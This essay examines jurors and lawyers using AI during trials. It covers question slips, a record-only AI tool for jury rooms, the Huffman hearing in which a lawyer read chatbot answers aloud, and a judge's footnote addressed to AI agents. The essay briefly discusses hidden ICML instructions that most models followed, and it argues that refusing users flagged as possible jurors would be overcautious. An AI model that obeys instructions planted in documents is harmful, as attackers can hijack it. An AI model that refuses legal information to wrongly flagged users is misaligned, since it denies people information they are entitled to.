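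In *Juror Notetaking and Question Asking During Trials*, Heuer and Penrod (1994) studied 160 real trials in 33 states, choosing at random which juries could ask witnesses questions. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed and were more confident that they had enough information to reach a responsible verdict. The questions did not seriously disrupt the trials. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) examined 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors are entitled to ask questions. Jurors submitted 829 questions, nearly 17 per trial, and the judges allowed about three-quarters of them.

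These studies show that jurors have many questions and use a legitimate way of asking when the judge offers one, whereas most jurors in the Australian survey did not know they could ask. Neither study set out to measure whether answering questions reduced jurors' own research. If it cut the share of jurors who look up legal terms from 6% to 3%, the share of 12-person juries with at least one such juror would fall from 52% to 31%, again assuming that jurors act independently. That would be a substantial improvement, but the drop to 3% is only a guess.

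Judges must also be willing to give useful answers. In February 2013, the jury trying Vicky Pryce, a British economist accused of perverting the course of justice, sent the judge ten questions, including a request to define reasonable doubt. He replied that "a reasonable doubt is a doubt which is reasonable" and that the law did not allow him to help much further. The jury failed to agree and he discharged it. English judges have good reason not to elaborate on the standard of proof, because a careless paraphrase can be grounds for appeal. But a juror who gets that reply may well go home and ask a chatbot, which will provide several definitions and an example.

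Questions take time, and lawyers worry that a juror who starts questioning witnesses will begin to take sides. Judges also have to refuse some questions. They often can't say whether the defendant has been in trouble before, for example, and refusing may make the juror more curious. Question slips are therefore much better suited to preventing searches about legal terms than searches about people. Judges can help by explaining why they can't answer, accepting anonymous questions, and replying the same day, before the juror has another evening to search on her phone.

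### An AI tool in the jury room

A court could go further and give jurors an AI tool that works only from the record. The Ninth Circuit's *2.17 Evidence in Electronic Format* is a partial precedent. It is a model instruction, last updated in July 2026, for trials in which jurors view exhibits on a computer. The computer contains only exhibits the judge has admitted. Technicians block access to the internet, and jurors must stop and tell the court if they find a way onto it. The drafting committee suggests that the two sides load the files together and check them before the jury retires. A party that doesn't object by then loses the right to object.

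The court could store a language model on the same computer and instruct it to answer only from the exhibits, the transcript and the judge's directions. If a jury were deciding the dispute over the leaking warehouse roof, a juror could ask where the first engineer discussed the drains and get the passage with a page number. This would help in a long trial, and she could check the answer against the page.

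Limiting the model to the record is harder than limiting the computer. The parties can inspect every file in a folder of exhibits, but not every answer a model might give. A model has also learned a great deal about drains, engineers and the law from its training, and telling it to ignore this knowledge may not always work. The parties could test the model beforehand. If 300 sample questions produced no bad answers, the true error rate on similar questions would probably be below about 1%. Jurors may ask quite different questions, though. A juror might ask "Which engineer is more believable?", and the court should not delegate that judgment to a program. A tool that only finds and quotes passages would avoid most of these problems but would be less helpful.

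A more basic problem with keeping a log is that jurors' questions reveal how deliberations are going. One purpose of a supervised tool is to let both sides see what it told the jury, but if a juror asks it for evidence that the defendant knew about the money, both lawyers can guess what is holding up the verdict.

A full log would show the lawyers far more than a technician might glimpse on a jury-room whiteboard, and the Ninth Circuit instruction guards against even that glimpse. If the printer breaks, the jury must stop deliberating while a technician is in the room, and jurors may not even mention which exhibit they were trying to view. The committee suggests that jurors cover any charts or vote tallies, and that the judge consider swearing the technician to secrecy.

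Sealing the log until after the verdict would protect the deliberations, but the parties would then learn of a misleading answer too late to correct it. The judge could instead show each answer to the lawyers before the jury receives it. This would fit existing practice, since jurors know that the lawyers will see their notes to the judge. The AI would then help the court answer jurors' notes quickly, perhaps by finding the relevant testimony in a 2,000-page transcript. This is less ambitious than putting a chatbot in the jury room, but it preserves both jury secrecy and the parties' right to reply.

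Courts already use AI for related tasks. Federal judges are exploring it for drafting jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Arbitration has moved faster, since the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator already drafts awards. An arbitral institution could also log an arbitrator's questions more easily than a court could log a jury's, because the rule protecting jurors' freedom to argue doesn't apply to arbitrators, although arbitrators' deliberations are normally confidential too.

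Such a tool would do nothing to stop a juror from looking for information the court has kept from her. It might also get jurors used to asking AI about the case during the day, which would make it harder to explain why they must not do so at night.

### A lawyer who kept asking his phone

A hearing in Illinois shows how someone can misuse even a tool built on case records. On 12 November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel heard argument in East St. Louis in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.* Darren Huffman alleged that the company had failed to accommodate his disability and had retaliated after he sued. When the judge asked a question, Huffman's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, requested a moment and typed on his phone.

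The lawyer told the judge he was "just writing notes" into a system that "pulls up my record for me", according to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026). She allowed this because she wanted his answers to be accurate. He then read most of his reply from the screen. *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that he did the same with each question she asked, and that some of the pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds.

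Rosenstengel eventually asked the lawyer whether he was using AI, and he readily said he was. She told him "to argue the case himself rather than relying on arguments generated by AI", but he kept using it. She later wrote that he had shown no sign of checking whether the answers were accurate or whether the arguments helped his client. She had no objection to a quick search of the record, but she considered him "almost entirely dependent on [AI] to address the court" (quoted in Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*).

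Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. His system worked offline and drew on a decade of case records, according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026). He also argued that AI can help workers in a weaker position defend their rights, according to 伊文's *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. That argument has some merit, since a large company can send several lawyers to a hearing and a worker may have only one. But it supports using AI to prepare for the hearing much more than reading out unchecked answers during it.

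On 30 November the judge ruled against Huffman and said the use of AI had not affected the result. She did not sanction Applewhite, but she changed her court's guidelines to reflect "what it previously thought went without saying". Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) quotes the new rule, which forbids lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". They may still use it to prepare documents, but they remain responsible for them.

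The rule may need to define "during trial", which could mean only while the court is sitting or could include the evenings of a three-week trial, when a lawyer might ask AI to check the next day's questions. Other judges see more room for AI in hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March that he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up, Bloomberg Law reports.

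Applewhite's disobedience is striking because he continued to consult AI after a direct warning from a judge who was watching him. It does not show that jurors are likely to do the same, because he had to answer on the spot and jurors do not. Courts also rarely see AI consultation happen. The court saw Applewhite do it because he had to type, wait and read in front of the person who had asked the question, but nobody would be watching a juror who did it at home.

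### Warnings from the chatbots themselves

Rosenstengel also addressed AI systems in a footnote on the last page of her 34-page order. She asked any AI agent that detects a user seeking legal analysis during a hearing or trial to warn the user that courts generally frown on this. She also wanted the agent to advise the user to check the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge's own requirements, according to Radar Digital. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reproduced the footnote in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026) and said it was unclear whether it would affect any program's behaviour.

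The judge's note probably won't have much effect. A chatbot can act on it only if a user uploaded the order, the chatbot found it on the web, or a company used it in training. Most models followed the hidden instructions that ICML planted, but those instructions were in the document that the reviewer had asked the model to read. The judge's note would have to influence a later conversation with somebody else, who may never have heard of *Huffman*. AI companies also train their models to be wary of instructions inside documents, because attackers use them to hijack AI agents. Applewhite's offline system might never have received the order.

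The companies that run chatbots could carry out the footnote's request much more reliably, by training their models to recognise these situations or by adding a standing instruction at the start of every conversation. If a user writes, "I'm on a jury and we're stuck on what malice means," the chatbot could reply that jurors must not research their case and that she should send the judge a note. This would help a juror who has misunderstood the rule and, unlike a leaflet or admonition, would reach her just as she was about to break it.

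No published test appears to have measured how often chatbots give such a warning. A researcher could easily run one by putting the same hundred legal and factual questions to several chatbots, with and without a statement that the user is a juror, and counting how often each one warned, refused or simply answered. Some conversations should mention jury service several messages earlier, since a model may respond to the mention only when it is in the question itself. Some chatbots have declined to rate how incriminating a piece of evidence was when asked to answer as a juror would, but they did so because they treated the rating as legal advice, which is a different concern. Asking for a role-play also does not tell a chatbot that the user is on a jury.

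Most jurors who ask a chatbot about a case would have no reason to mention that they are jurors, so the chatbot often lacks the information that determines whether its answer is appropriate. The question "what is joint enterprise" could also come from a law student, a novelist or a defendant's mother. When Zhang and her co-authors held workshops with 20 legal experts on when chatbots should help with legal questions, the first group of factors that emerged concerned the user.

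Guessing which users are jurors works badly because so few of the people who ask legal questions are jurors. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them is sitting on a relevant case, and that a classifier identifies 90% of jurors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 jurors and about 10,000 other people, so more than 99% of those flagged would not be jurors. If the chatbot refused to answer everyone the classifier flagged, it would deny legal information to thousands of people who are entitled to it, including some who have no lawyer.

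A mistaken warning does much less harm. A chatbot could add one sentence to its answers about criminal defences, telling jurors to ask the judge instead. But people soon stop reading notices that never apply to them.

Some clues that a user is a juror are stronger than a legal term. A user may mention a foreperson, upload a photograph of a numbered exhibit, or ask about a defendant whose trial is in the news that week. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations may even have a record of her summons, because it helped her write to her employer about taking time off. Using that record to warn her seems reasonable. Reporting her to the court seems harder to justify, because the company would have to disclose a private conversation based on a guess, and people would learn not to tell chatbots that they were jurors.

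Search engines could also leave out AI summaries when someone searches for the name of a defendant on trial. They would need an up-to-date list of trials from the courts. The ordinary results would remain, so Juror 5 could still have opened the same articles.

Warnings are most useful for jurors who want to obey. A determined juror who is refused can rephrase the question without mentioning the jury, or try another program. In the crowd-work experiment, asking people not to use AI reduced admitted use more than actual use, and scolding warnings might similarly lead jurors to hide their use. Providers could reduce this risk by explaining how to ask the judge, which gives the juror another way to pursue her question.

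### Tenzer's case for tolerating harmless phone use

Tenzer argues that people who grew up with smartphones will not stop using them for a trial, and that phone bans, warnings and penalties do little except make jury service less attractive. She thinks judges should tolerate messages in which jurors only share their feelings or complain of boredom. In one California case, a juror repeatedly posted on Facebook about how long the trial was taking, and an appeal court found the posts harmless.

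She proposes that judges assess such messages in two steps. A judge would first ask whether the message was really about the case, and would treat it as misconduct only if it showed that the juror could not remain impartial. If it did, the judge would order a new trial only if the message had compromised the jury so badly that the defendant did not receive unbiased consideration.

Her proposal would change less for AI than it first appears to, because she still counts outside research as misconduct. A juror who asked a chatbot what malice means would still break the rule. The court would then consider factors such as how much the jury had discussed the answer and when jurors learned of it, much as courts do now. Her proposal could, however, excuse a juror who told a chatbot that jury duty was dull.

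Judges already show some of the tolerance she wants. Of the 30 judges in Dunn's first survey who had detected a juror using social media, eight warned the juror and let her stay, nine removed her and only four declared a mistrial, according to figures Tenzer cites. A narrower rule might also be a relief to jurors like those in Thomas's 2013 survey who believed they could not even check their email.

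Her evidence about young jurors is weak. She cites a marketing agency's claim that they have an attention span of eight seconds, and a poll in which 50% of people aged 18 to 29 saw jury service as part of good citizenship, compared with 70% of older people. Neither shows that young jurors break the rules more often than older ones. The jurors in the known cases include a solicitor with 25 years' experience and a university lecturer, so the temptation is evidently not confined to the young.

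Tenzer regards a post about one's feelings as the modern version of grumbling to a spouse after a long day in court. That comparison also works less well for chatbots, because a chatbot always replies, while a spouse might not. If a juror writes that the accountant's evidence was endless and she didn't trust him, the chatbot may express sympathy, ask why, or explain how accountants conceal losses. Her complaint has then become a conversation about a witness, even though she didn't ask a question.

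A court also has to be able to read a message to know that it was harmless. In Tenzer's own opening example, a juror in a New York murder trial exchanged about 7,000 texts despite dozens of warnings, and the trial judge found that they had not made her biased. New York's highest court ordered a new trial in 2019, noting that she had also visited news sites covering the case, lied about her conduct, deleted some of the messages and erased her browsing history. If a rule excuses harmless conversations, a juror who has had a harmful one has a reason to delete it and say it was harmless.

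Relying on appeals would also protect only the defendant in a criminal trial. An American acquittal generally stands even if a juror's use of a chatbot led the jury to acquit a guilty man. In a civil case either party can appeal, but both then pay for a second trial that a clearer warning might have prevented.

Tenzer's argument is stronger on remedies than on rules. A new trial harms witnesses and victims as well as the parties, and courts should not order one because a juror asked a chatbot how to spell "plaintiff". They can be lenient about that without letting jurors decide for themselves which questions are harmless. English courts already apply an absolute ban on research but overturn a conviction only if it is unsafe. A juror needs a rule she can apply alone at home in a few seconds, while a judge deciding whether to order a new trial has time to hear evidence about the chatbot's answer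 and who heard it.
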